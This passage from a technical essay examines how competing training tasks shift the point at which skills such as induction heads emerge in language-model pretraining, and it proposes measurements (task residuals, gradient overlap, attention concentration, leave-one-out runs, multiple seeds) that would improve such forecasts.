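Removing a task can cause the opposite error. In the fourth row, if researchers had fitted the forecast with A present, they would have found a factor of about 1.74. If they then removed A, they would still forecast step 9,550, but the skill would appear at step 6,550. If A had been helping the skill, as the rival strategy helped in-context learning in Singh and colleagues' experiments, removing it would make the skill appear later than forecast.

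Predicting how solving task A early will affect the timing of the skill requires knowing how the tasks are coupled. If A delays the last stage of learning only while A is unsolved, the skill will appear sooner than forecast. If the heads keep the patterns they learned for A, the skill may appear much later or never.

Another task could even determine whether the skill appears at all. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* gives a boundary for induction based on two properties of the text: how often a token recurs, and how reliably the same token follows it again. The boundary is

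reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378).

The same continuation must follow about 37% of the time if 10% of tokens are recurrences, and about 48% of the time if only 5% are. Text with a reliability of 40% would therefore meet the requirement at 10%, but would fall short if researchers doubled the data with material that had no recurrences, which would halve the share to 5%. Dong's results suggest that this would matter only if the added material gave the model something to learn, since random tokens did no harm.

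Howe may have seen the same effect. In an early version of the language in which the previous token was useful, there was so much other structure to learn that induction did not appear within the training budget. Howe hypothesizes that competition for the gradient may also explain why the alarm comes about 84% of the way through the wait.

### Measurements that would improve a forecast

The first useful addition would be each task's residual, because it indicates how long a task can keep competing. Dong's single copying task stopped mattering once the model had learned it, so an earlier forecast would have needed revision. Kumar's refit error, measured with the trunk frozen, is a better guide to a task's residual than its loss, which is only a rough guide. Researchers should also record the task's gradient, because in a narrow trunk it can be zero even when the residual is large.

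The second thing to measure is the overlap between the directions that tasks use. *Ensemble Prediction of Task Affinity for Efficient Multi-Task Learning* (2026) describes a way to do this that takes little compute. At each step, it compares one task's update with another task's gradient and divides the result by the other task's loss. These scores vary so much from step to step that the method averages them over all of training. Averages over shorter periods would be safer for forecasting when a skill will appear, because a conflict that lasts only as long as one task's plateau could disappear in the overall average.

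Gradients also won't reveal a head that has stopped responding, but tracking how concentrated each head's attention has become would help. In Dong's experiment, this measure had a correlation of 0.93 with the extra delay. A forecaster could then combine the precursor with a count of the heads still free to complete the circuit.

Finally, short runs with one task left out would measure coupling directly. Researchers could take a checkpoint from before the skill's precursor has formed, continue training with and without task A, and compare when the precursor appears. If Howe's proportion holds, runs that stop at the precursor cover about 84% of the wait. They would detect a task that delays the precursor but miss one that blocks only the last stage, so at least a few runs should continue until the skill appears.

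Leaving out each of K tasks in turn takes K + 1 full training runs, including the one with all of them, and still doesn't show what happens when two are missing. Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, avoid most of the retraining. They use gradients from a trained model to estimate performance for many subsets of tasks, then fit a function that predicts performance for any subset. The function can represent cases in which two tasks together have an effect that neither has alone. Its estimates correlated 25% better with true leave-one-out results than those of earlier methods.

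The method by Zhang and colleagues predicts how well a model will perform, not when a skill will appear. It also assumes that the model's output changes almost linearly as the weights move away from their trained values, which is unlikely to hold across a plateau and a sudden improvement. The method could help researchers choose which tasks to leave out, but they would still need real training runs to measure the delay.

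They would also need several seeds per mixture. If the onsets in Howe's 30 runs were roughly normally distributed, their range implies a standard deviation of about 430 steps. With five runs per mixture, a delay shorter than about 550 steps, or 8% of the time to onset, would be hard to distinguish from chance. Onsets varied much more between the Pythia seeds in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, so with five runs per mixture on those skills, only much longer delays would be detectable.
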